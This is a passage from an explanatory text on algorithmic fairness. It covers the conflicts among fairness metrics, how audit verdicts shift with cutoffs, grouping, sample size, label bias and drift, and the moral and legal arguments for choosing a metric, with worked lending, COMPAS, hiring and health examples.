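When two groups have equal base rates, a model can satisfy all the metrics, but a bad model can still treat identical groups differently. A perfect predictor has equal error rates and equal reliability across groups, but it violates demographic parity when the base rates differ. A rule that ignores applicants' characteristics, such as a lottery, satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

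Editing the data to create the first exception can hide a disparity without removing it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. Smola and Smola rule out the related idea of stripping the data of every trace of group membership before training. If the stripped data look the same for both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, they carry no information about the outcome.

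Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, asked which metrics for yes-or-no decisions can be satisfied at the same time when base rates differ. They considered seven: demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, equally reliable refusals, accuracy parity and "treatment equality", which requires the same ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals in each group. Any two are compatible, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three are, and no set of four is. The examples in the table are invented and use the lender's base rates of 50% and 20%.

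| Metrics that hold together | Example, the same in both groups | What then differs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, accuracy parity | 80%, 20% and 80% (the original lender) | Reliability of approvals: 80%, 50% |
| Equal true positive rates, predictive parity, treatment equality | 80%, 80%, and one wrongful refusal per wrongful approval | False positive rate: 20%, 5% |
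| Equal false positive rates, equally reliable refusals, treatment equality | 10%, 90%, and one wrongful refusal per wrongful approval | True positive rate: 90%, 60% |
| Predictive parity, equally reliable refusals, accuracy parity | 90%, 90% and 90% | Selection rate: 50%, 12.5% |
| Demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates | Approve 30% of everyone at random | Reliability of approvals: 50%, 20% |

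Another seven pairs of metrics can be satisfied together, but not alongside any third metric. Four pair demographic parity with one of predictive parity, equally reliable refusals, accuracy parity or treatment equality. The other three are equal true positive rates with equally reliable refusals, equal false positive rates with predictive parity, and accuracy parity with treatment equality.

Defrance and De Bie count a combination of metrics as compatible if it leaves the numbers in the confusion table some freedom to vary, over a range of base rates, even if the resulting decisions are worthless. They therefore include the lottery in the last row, though they acknowledge that other researchers class it as impossible. Some compatible pairs also require deliberate errors. A lender with perfect foresight that had to meet both demographic parity and accuracy parity could do no better than approve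 35% of each group. It would turn away 150 people in group A who it knows will repay and lend to 150 people in group B who it knows will not, making the wrong decision for 15% of applicants in each group.

Smola and Smola's main theorem concerns criteria that compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as whether the model approves a person. If the groups' data differ at all, then however many of these criteria a model satisfies, one can construct another that it violates, even when base rates are equal. The extra criterion may measure something nobody cares about, but the theorem means that a model can pass a long list of tests and still treat the groups differently in a way the tests don't measure.

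### How large the gaps have to be

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, but few people would object to a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The theorems' importance therefore depends on how large the gaps must be.

For demographic parity and equalized odds, Smola and Smola derive a simple minimum:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR),

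where the error-rate gaps are the differences in true and false positive rates, and TPR − FPR may come from either group. The lender's minimum is 18 points, and all of it shows up in its selection rates. It could move some of the gap into the error rates, but it could not reduce the total without becoming worse at telling good risks from bad.

On ProPublica's counts, the minimum gap for COMPAS is only about 3.5 points, because the base rates differ by 12 points and the labels only weakly separated reoffenders from other people. The actual gaps were 24 points in the share of defendants labeled higher-risk and 21 points in the error rates, so this particular conflict did not require gaps that large. Keeping the scores calibrated and applying one cutoff to everybody is a much stricter requirement.

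Camp studies that requirement under two assumptions. The first is that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in both groups, and that this rate rises with the score. The second, known as the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that the share of the higher-base-rate group receiving a given score, divided by the other group's share, rises with the score. The five-band lending score meets both assumptions. It meets the second because group A is spread evenly over the bands, while group B has fewer people in the higher bands. COMPAS scores approximately meet both, and Camp cites evidence of the same pattern in models of loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions.

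Under these assumptions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate at every cutoff that accepts some applicants and rejects others. Its positive decisions are also at least as likely to be correct. Demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates therefore all fail. This result is stronger than the older theorems, which allow a model to satisfy some of the metrics if it gives up others.

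Camp also proves minimum sizes for some of the gaps, expressed as ratios. If the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, either the false negative rate in group B is at least 2.5 times that in group A (50 ÷ 20), or the false positive rate in group A is at least 1.6 times that in group B (80 ÷ 50). With a cutoff of 60% on the lending score, the lender wrongly refuses 36% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 78% in group B, a ratio of 2.2. Because this is below 2.5, the false positive rates must differ by a factor of at least 1.6. They are 16% in group A and 2% in group B, well above that minimum.

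For COMPAS, the corresponding minimum ratios are about 1.3 for false negatives and 1.25 for false positives, and the actual ratios were 1.7 and 1.9. Some disparity was unavoidable for a tool with those scores and a single cutoff. The ratios also depend on where the cutoff falls and how the scores are spread, so the excess over the minimum does not prove a separate fault. Camp concludes that error-rate gaps are poor evidence of unfairness where base rates differ, but warns against using the result as an excuse not to check algorithms for harm.

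### Settling for nearly equal

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorems matter less in practice because people who build these systems usually accept small differences. They first looked at false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Suppose each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by Δ, where Δ is at least 2γ. The share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the three tolerances is

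4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ².

With a tolerance of 5 points, every pair qualifies when the base-rate gap is 10 points, and 56% qualify at the lender's gap of 30 points. The formula counts every pair equally, including those of models too inaccurate to use.

Replacing accuracy with positive predictive value brings back Chouldechova's conflict, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it. They rounded all the rates to whole percentages and counted by computer the combinations that satisfied the metrics. There were 3,640 when the groups had to match exactly and 199,314 when each rate could differ by up to 10 percentage points. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many solutions for base-rate gaps below 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

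Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. For each of 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and protected trait, they looked for a way to select people that met all three tolerances when 30% of those selected were false positives. They found one in 29 cases, though sometimes only for certain numbers of selections. In one of these cases the base-rate gap was 45 points, and they found a solution only when selecting 5% to 10% of people. Two of the three failures were Ukrainian school exams with gaps of 6 and 18 points, where the outcome was uncommon. They also show that splitting people by several traits at once never narrows the widest base-rate gap and usually widens it, which makes a solution harder to find.

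The 29 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because the computer chose people using their actual outcomes, which no lender knows when deciding on a loan. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, some function could select it, but that function might simply be a list of names. They leave open how to train a model to find such a set from the data available beforehand.

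Their measure of tolerance is also easier to satisfy when few people are selected. Suppose the lender approves only a fifth of the creditworthy applicants in each group and keeps its approvals 80% reliable. In group A, 100 good risks and 25 bad ones get loans, and in group B, 40 and 10 do. The false positive rates are now 5% and 1.25%, which are within 5 points of each other, but the lender has refused 80% of the people who would have repaid. The first rate is still four times the second, just as 20% was four times 5% when the lender approved most creditworthy applicants. When reliability and true positive rates are equal across groups, Chouldechova's identity fixes the ratio of the false positive rates, so lending less shrinks only the difference between them.

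### Base rates can move

All of these results describe a single set of people with fixed outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues say they take the data as given, wherever it came from. But repeated decisions can change the base rates that the conflict depends on.

Suppose a model identifies pupils at risk of failing so that they can get tutoring. Without help, 40% of pupils would fail at one school and 20% at another. The model identifies three-quarters of these pupils at each school, and tutoring keeps half of those identified from failing. The failure rates drop to 25% and 12.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.5. If the improvement carries over to the next year's predictions and the model separates pupils as well as before, Smola and Smola's minimum falls by the same proportion. Bell and colleagues also see reducing the social inequalities behind base-rate gaps as a way to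 ease the conflict.

Lending can work in the opposite direction. If the lender approves half of group B and 300 of those borrowers default, their debts and damaged credit records may make them less able to repay the next loan. Selection rates would be equal this year, but the base rates could be further apart in the next round of lending.

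## What makes fairness results change on real data

Different metrics can disagree by mathematical necessity, and tests of language models often disagree because they measure different things. But an auditor can also apply one metric to one lender and reach different verdicts, depending on the lender's cutoff, how the auditor groups people, how many records there are, what counts as a good outcome and when the audit takes place.

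### Moving the cutoff

The table applies four cutoffs to the calibrated lending score described earlier.

| Approve scores above | Selection rates (A, B) | Impact ratio | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80%, 30% | 0.38 | 31.0 points | 42.8 points |
| 40% | 60%, 13% | 0.22 | 44.5 points | 29.6 points |
| 60% | 40%, 6% | 0.15 | 42.0 points | 14.0 points |
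| 80% | 20%, 1% | 0.05 | 31.5 points | 3.9 points |

The scores are the same in every row, but an auditor who lets false positive rates differ by up to five points would pass the lender only at the strictest cutoff. The gap is small there because the lender approves so few people. That cutoff also has the worst impact ratio, with 200 approvals in group A and 10 in group B.

Institutions often choose cutoffs for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction for course withdrawal* studies models that predict which students will drop a course. It recomputes its group metrics at five cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 because a university's cutoff depends partly on how many students its advisers can meet with.

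Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, found a similar pattern in face recognition. The software, FaceNet, turns each photograph into a list of numbers and matches two photographs if their lists are similar enough. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. Alsayed tested FaceNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public photograph collection, and raised the similarity required for a match step by step. The largest gap between groups in false positive rates fell towards zero, while the largest gap in false negative rates rose towards 100 percentage points. An auditor who measured only false positives would therefore have concluded that the software was becoming fairer.

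### The Fairness Disagreement Index

Alsayed also proposed a single number for how much metrics disagree about the same groups. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rescale each metric so that the group with the lowest value gets 0 and the group with the highest gets 1.
2. For each pair of metrics, average the differences between their rescaled values across the groups. Call this *D*.
3. Rank the groups by each metric, and average the differences between the two rankings. Call this *R*.
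4. Average ½*D* + ½*R* over all pairs of metrics.

An index of zero means perfect agreement. For FaceNet, the index fell only from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. For ArcFace, another face-recognition model, it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement and concludes that such disagreement is a general property of fairness evaluation.

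The photographs came without demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). These are not protected groups, so the results don't measure bias by race or sex. In one set of results, accuracy was 90% for A–F and 83% for S–Z, and Alsayed calculated no confidence intervals. If grouping people by initial can produce a seven-point gap, a similar gap between men and women would need a confidence interval before anyone drew a conclusion from it.

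The index also combines accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either. In the same set of results, the A–F group did best on accuracy, false positives and false negatives, and the S–Z group did worst on all three. All three metrics rank the groups in the same order, yet the formula gives 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers lowers it to 0.02. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from this mismatch. The finding about thresholds does not depend on the index and is more convincing.

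Systems that predict a number, such as a grade or an insurance charge, have no cutoff to move, but an auditor still has to choose how to estimate the metric. One way is to train a second model to guess each person's group from the prediction, then calculate the metric from the odds it assigns. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compares several such models on data about law students, crime and insurance, and finds that they give inconsistent values for the same metric. This is partly because a guess made with 99% confidence has odds of 99 to 1, while one with 99.9% confidence has odds of 999 to 1, so a few extreme guesses can dominate the result. On artificial data, limiting the extreme probabilities generally brought the methods' results closer together.

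### Drawing the groups

Suppose a company's software recommends applicants for two jobs. For the first job, it recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. For the second, it recommends 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.60 for each job. If the company pools the jobs, the totals are 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, and the ratio is 1. Because pooling can hide disparities in this way, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which studies recommendations that the vendor pymetrics made for many employers, argues that auditors should analyse each position separately.

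The result also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. Suppose a CV filter passes 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the employer then interviews those who passed and hires ten men and ten women. The filter has an impact ratio of 0.50, while the whole process has a ratio of 1. Under the text of the Uniform Guidelines that the EEOC kept, agencies usually took no action over individual stages if the whole process showed no adverse impact. An employer could therefore pass while using a filter that would fail on its own.

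Broad categories hide differences in the same way. Under the guidelines, employers counted Asians and Pacific Islanders together. If an employer hired 45 of 90 Asian applicants, 2 of 10 Pacific Islanders and half of all other applicants, the combined group's rate would be 47%, close to the 50% for everyone else. The rate for Pacific Islanders alone would be 20%, but ten applicants are too few to rule out chance.

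### Small samples

An employer hires 200 of 500 applicants from group A (40%) and 15 of 50 from group B (30%). The impact ratio is 0.75, so the employer fails the four-fifths test. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − *p*_B)/*x*_B + (1 − *p*_A)/*x*_A],

where *p* is a group's selection rate and *x* is the number of people hired from it. Here that is √(0.70/15 + 0.60/200), or 0.223. The 95% confidence interval is then

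0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.223) = 0.48 to 1.16.

The data are compatible with an employer that hires group B applicants half as readily as group A applicants, and with one that slightly favours group B. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 applicants in group B, so more records on group A would barely reduce it.

The employer needed to hire at least 16 people from group B to pass. If everyone had a 40% chance of being hired, and group A's observed rate stayed at 40%, the employer would still fail about one time in ten by hiring 15 or fewer of the 50 people in group B. If group B's chance were actually 30%, the employer would still pass about 43% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.65 and 0.86. That would be good evidence of a disparity, but not that the ratio is below four-fifths.

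Researchers have known for decades that the four-fifths rule makes both kinds of mistake. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* concludes that it misses many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial share of fair employers. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found in simulations that adding a test of statistical significance removed many of the false alarms. But Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, found that such tests have limited value when there are few applicants, because they seldom detect real disparities.

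For very small groups, no result can be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated where this limit lies in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all applicants, their test finds a disparity in a group of ten only when at least nine are rejected, so it would not flag the employer that turned away eight of ten Pacific Islanders. Selective employers and lenders are the hardest to check. If a system rejects 90% of applicants, the test can find a disparity only in a group of at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because even 35 rejections in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time.

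*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups "unresolved" instead of clearing them, and examining other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how the organisation behaves. The Uniform Guidelines also let agencies consider results over a longer period, or results from another employer that used the same procedure in similar circumstances. This is sensible, but older results may not apply if the system has since changed.

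Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, compared two ways of deciding when to act on a fairness gap, using 38 audits of benchmark datasets. Based only on the size of the gap, they would have fixed the model in 32 audits. When they also considered the uncertainty and the number of people in the smaller group, they would have fixed it in 8, collected more data in 20 and continued monitoring in 4. In their simulations, the rule based only on size raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of the cases that did. Their own method reduced these rates to 4% and 5%, but it did much worse when real bias was very rare, because it delayed action too long while gathering evidence.

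Even a large medical dataset can have too few cases for a fairness comparison, because metrics such as the true positive rate use only the patients who had the outcome. In one comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which includes a diabetes dataset, the rates were based on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If the model missed one more of the 31, that group's rate would fall by about three percentage points. Those 31 readmissions came from only 24 patients, so some patients were counted more than once. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of the field, urges caution about metrics that compare groups' average scores without any measure of uncertainty.

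### Guessing who belongs to which group

Many organisations do not record race or sex, so an auditor has to infer them, for example from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in those guesses can make a system look more or less fair than it is.

The lender that approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.64. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and an auditor mislabels a quarter of each as the other, with errors unrelated to who gets a loan. The people labelled A are then 750 from group A and 250 from group B, and the lender approved 455 of them. It approved 365 of the 1,000 people labelled B. The auditor's errors raise the measured ratio to 0.80, so the lender passes the four-fifths test.

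Now suppose the auditor guesses each applicant's group from their address, and the only people misclassified are 200 members of group B who live in wealthy districts where most residents belong to group A. The lender approved 120 of them. Counting them in group A raises that group's approval rate to 52% and leaves group B with 200 approvals out of 800, or 25%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls to 0.48, which makes the lender look less fair than it is. An auditor therefore needs to know both how accurate the guesses are on average and whether misclassified people get loans at unusual rates. Checking those rates requires at least a sample of people whose group is known.

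American employers may soon have less of this information. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which employers summarise the race and sex of their employees, along with the related record-keeping rules. Those reports leave out rejected applicants, so they cannot give a selection rate by themselves. The Uniform Guidelines had given employers another reason to keep data, because agencies could infer adverse impact if an employer kept none and had few workers from a group.

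### Predicting the wrong outcome

Every metric that compares error rates or reliability is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. If the records misrepresent one group, which researchers call label bias, a system can predict the recorded outcomes very well and still treat that group badly.

The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of need (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). Because health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Choosing patients by a closer measure of need would have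 raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the model predicted costs equally well for both groups. A check against recorded costs would therefore have found little wrong.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
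| Seriously ill | 200 | 200 |
| High future costs | 200 | 100 |
| Chosen for extra care | 200 | 100 |
| True positive rate if high cost is the outcome | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate if serious illness is the outcome | 100% | 50% |

This model predicts high costs perfectly, so it satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration when cost is the outcome. When the outcome is illness, however, it misses half of the Black patients who need help. Demographic parity would have revealed a problem because it compares only selection rates, and the model selects Black patients half as often. But a sound model would also fail demographic parity if one group really were sicker.

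*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the cost model would also have passed an ordinary validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. The mistake was using cost as a proxy for need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* traces the difference in costs to unequal access to care. People from racial minorities are less likely to seek treatment than others who are equally sick, so their costs are lower.

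The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Obermeyer and colleagues said they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. But the same mechanism can operate wherever an institution records something easier to measure than what it cares about. The COMPAS figures, for example, count new arrests, not new crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its members are more likely to appear in the data as reoffenders, which changes the group's base rate and error rates.

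### Change after deployment

A fairness result can also change over time because the applicants change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the lender keeps approving 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, but an advertising campaign attracts more creditworthy applicants from group B, raising the share who would repay from 20% to 40%. The selection rate in group B rises from 32% to 44% and the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.88, so the lender now passes the four-fifths test it had failed. If a recession instead cut the share to 10%, the ratio would fall to 0.52 and the lender would fail by more. The equalized-odds result would not change in either case, because it depends only on the two approval rates, which stay at 80% and 20%.

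The population a model scores can change quickly. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that international enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and that the federal government capped student visas in 2024. A model trained on one decade's students would score a very different mix in the next.

Engineers also alter models to make them cheaper to run, often by storing their numbers with fewer digits. *Same Model, Different People* tests how this affects 60 pass-or-fail verdicts on whether a gap between groups exceeds five points. Changing the numerical format reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts in which the confidence interval included the five-point limit, and none of the other 43. Auditors can therefore expect verdicts to change mainly where the original result was already uncertain.

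A stricter test, which requires evidence that the gap is under five points, gave less stable results. One employment model had a 3.9-point gap between the sexes, with an interval of 3.2 to 4.6, and passed easily. After the model was converted to a compact format, the evidence no longer met the usual standard.

Fairness results can also change when customers adjust the scores of a model they have bought. McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to simulate a college that buys a model to identify struggling students and can adjust its scores but cannot see inside it. They tried six published methods for making the results fairer. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two of the methods, as the researchers had implemented them, helped groups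 that were already ahead, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A college's fairness metrics could converge across groups while struggling students in some groups were still not flagged to advisers.

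## How a metric is chosen

A lender can't close every gap if its model is imperfect and base rates differ between groups of borrowers, so someone has to decide which gaps matter. Philosophers have made moral arguments for each of the main metrics, and some researchers would choose a metric based on how the data became biased. The law also limits what an institution may do about a gap it finds.

### Calibration and the coin example

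Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only common metric that could be a requirement of fairness. Hedden reasons that fairness does not require a metric if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it, and describes an algorithm that seems perfectly fair but violates ten of the eleven metrics discussed.

The algorithm predicts coin tosses. Each person receives a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. A label on the coin gives its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Room A holds 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B holds 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their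 labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (algorithm predicts heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

These gaps arise because room A's coins are mostly far from 50% and therefore easier to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain them, since the base rates are equal. Only calibration holds, because 75% of the people with a score of 75% get heads, and the same match holds at every other score.

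Hedden also gives a reason to value calibration. If a score of 70% corresponded to different risks in two groups, a judge would have to consider a defendant's group to interpret it. But Hedden does not claim calibration is enough for fairness, and accepts that gaps in the other metrics can be evidence of a problem.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant and has to estimate the risk from other people's records. They argue that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet extra conditions, possibly including equal error rates. This shows a gap in Hedden's argument but does not establish that fairness requires any particular metric. Hedden also has a partial answer. If defendants are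 randomly assigned to rooms, the error rates of any calibrated prediction of reoffending may again differ between the rooms, although nobody has been disadvantaged by their room. It is still disputed whether a room can stand in for race, which affects where people live, what they earn and how the police treat them.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. Calibration by race does not guarantee calibration by sex, as COMPAS illustrated, so a judge who knows only that a score is calibrated by race does not know what it means for a black woman. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Hu finds the same problem in other group metrics when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals, so the objection removes an apparent advantage of calibration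 but does not favour another metric.

Others doubt that fairness requires even calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not ordinarily think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where a lack of calibration is unfair and another where it is not. The cases differ in how the scores affect people's interests.

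### Who bears the mistakes

Supporters of equal error rates point out that a defendant wrongly held in jail gains nothing from scores being equally reliable for both races. They argue that an institution should care equally about the groups it judges, and that it fails to do so if blameless members of one group face a higher risk of undeserved harm than blameless members of another.

Which errors count as harm depends on how the prediction is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a risk score that leads to jail in one place and to helpful services in another. A high false positive rate among black defendants seems unfair to them in the first case but not in the second. The entry also describes what the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so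 those who would repay a loan have trouble proving it. Group B's creditworthy applicants have this problem under the calibrated lending score, which on average rates them well below group A's creditworthy applicants.

The coin rooms show the problem with a strict requirement. To lower room B's false positive rate from 40% to 30%, the algorithm would have to predict tails for a quarter of the people with 60% coins, and most of those predictions would be wrong. Room B's true positive rate would fall from 60% to 45%, even further below room A's 90%. Error rates depend partly on how many people in a group are close calls, and a decision-maker may be unable to change that number.

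Often, though, a lender can improve its predictions by collecting better data. The encyclopedia describes a condition from Lazar and Stone under which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. The model in room B passes despite its higher error rate, because nothing could improve its predictions. A lender's model would fail if the lender had never collected records of rent payments, which might identify reliable borrowers in group B. An auditor who uses this condition needs to know both the error rates and which improvements were available.

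### When past discrimination shaped the base rates

Perfect predictions would settle the dispute over errors, but they would not satisfy everyone who objects to unequal selection. In the *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Ben Eidelson identifies a concern that grows as algorithms become more accurate. If merit is unjustly distributed, a procedure that correctly identifies it will reward people for advantages they should not have had. Suppose employers have long refused to hire people from group B, and fewer of its members can repay a loan as a result. A lender that predicts repayment accurately will approve fewer of them, which adds a second disadvantage to the first. Equal selection rates would stop the lender from passing on the effects of that discrimination.

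The argument assumes that discrimination caused the gap and that a positive decision helps the people who get it. Neither is always true. A job or a college place can give someone skills they were denied, but a loan they cannot repay may leave them worse off.

Even where both premises hold, the lender may not be the right institution to repair the injustice. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of how society distributes resources. Hedden makes a similar point about congestion charges, which cost poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, but this works only if the taxes are actually cut. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant can fairly object if nobody has carried out the better remedy.

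### Weighing consequences instead

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) prefer not to choose among parity metrics. They argue that requiring equal error rates or forbidding the use of protected traits can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee fairness. In an expanded version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues treat an algorithm as a policy and compare its effects with those of the alternatives.

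An example from diabetes screening shows how demographic parity can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a blood test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds a certain level, and that 600 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another are above it. Screening 45% of each group would satisfy demographic parity, but 150 people in the first group would miss a test they need, and 150 in the second would have one they do not need. Using the same risk cutoff for everyone would serve both groups better.

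College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about the goals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that when a committee values both academic preparation and diversity, several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that are worse on both counts than another available policy. One criterion can be met only by admitting every applicant with the same probability.

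Someone still has to decide how much academic preparation a college should give up for more diversity, or how many wrongful refusals a lender should accept to avoid one default. The bank that approves anyone with more than a 75% chance of repaying has weighed only its own profits and losses. If it must also count the harm to applicants, it needs a figure for that harm, and it has a reason to choose a low one. An outsider can compute a parity metric from a table of decisions, but must agree with the institution about what counts as good before judging whether a policy has good consequences. The policy with better consequences may also be illegal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

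### How the data came to be biased

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, offer a way to choose a metric based on facts about the data. Their goal is counterfactual fairness, which cannot be observed directly, but they prove that in each of three situations a system is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies a particular group metric.

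| Source of bias | Example | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Hospital records cover only people who had lab tests, and both illness and wealth make testing more likely | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on its own customers, and both finances and group affect who chooses that bank | Calibration (here, equally reliable approvals and refusals) |

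Measurement error can be a reason to choose demographic parity. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit crimes, but police record all the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded base rates would be 20% and 10%. A system that relies only on facts unaffected by group membership would flag equal shares of both groups, so unequal shares would mean that the police's bias had affected the predictions.

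In the hospital example, suppose wealthy patients often get tested when they are healthy and poor patients rarely do. The records might contain 180 sick and 400 healthy patients in the wealthy group, and 100 sick and 80 healthy patients in the poor group. A system that catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in each group satisfies equalized odds. It flags 32% of all the wealthy patients and 49% of all the poor ones. That gap comes from a difference in who got tested, and forcing the two shares to match would make the diagnoses worse.

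In the third situation, the bank's customers from group A might mostly have clean payment records, while those from group B mostly have poor ones. If, in both groups, 90% of people with clean records and 50% of people with poor ones repay, approving only people with clean records makes decisions equally reliable across groups. The bank could still approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

To use these results, an auditor needs to know how the outcomes were recorded, who is missing from the data and why, and whether group membership affects the outcome itself. The auditor cannot learn the first of these from the recorded outcomes alone, because a low recorded crime rate could mean either that few people offended or that police missed many who did. A survey of crime victims might help. If several kinds of bias are present, all three metrics may be unsuitable.

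The last requirement is the most restrictive. Anthis and Veitch assume that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that it comes from how the data were produced and that group membership does not affect the outcome. If job discrimination has made people in group B less able to repay, the assumption fails. The results therefore do not cover the case where the argument for equal selection is strongest. They also assume that causal effects do not cancel out exactly, and they depend on what it means to change someone's race, which is disputed.

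Anthis and Veitch tested the theory by adding each kind of bias to census income data with an invented protected group. Their counterfactually fair model reduced the predicted gap to less than half a percentage point in all three cases. With measurement error, it was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77% to 83%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82% to 80%). A fair model can therefore appear less accurate because its predictions are checked against biased records. The researchers added the bias themselves, so the experiment does not show that an auditor could identify the bias in real data.

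### What the law allows

In discrimination cases, courts mostly consider whether a practice disadvantages a group and whether there is a good enough reason for it. European Union equality directives define indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. They set no numerical limit. A claimant might begin by showing a gap in selection rates, and the defendant would then have to justify the practice, so its accuracy would be relevant. A system's failure to meet demographic parity can therefore start a case without deciding it. American disparate-impact law has a similar structure.

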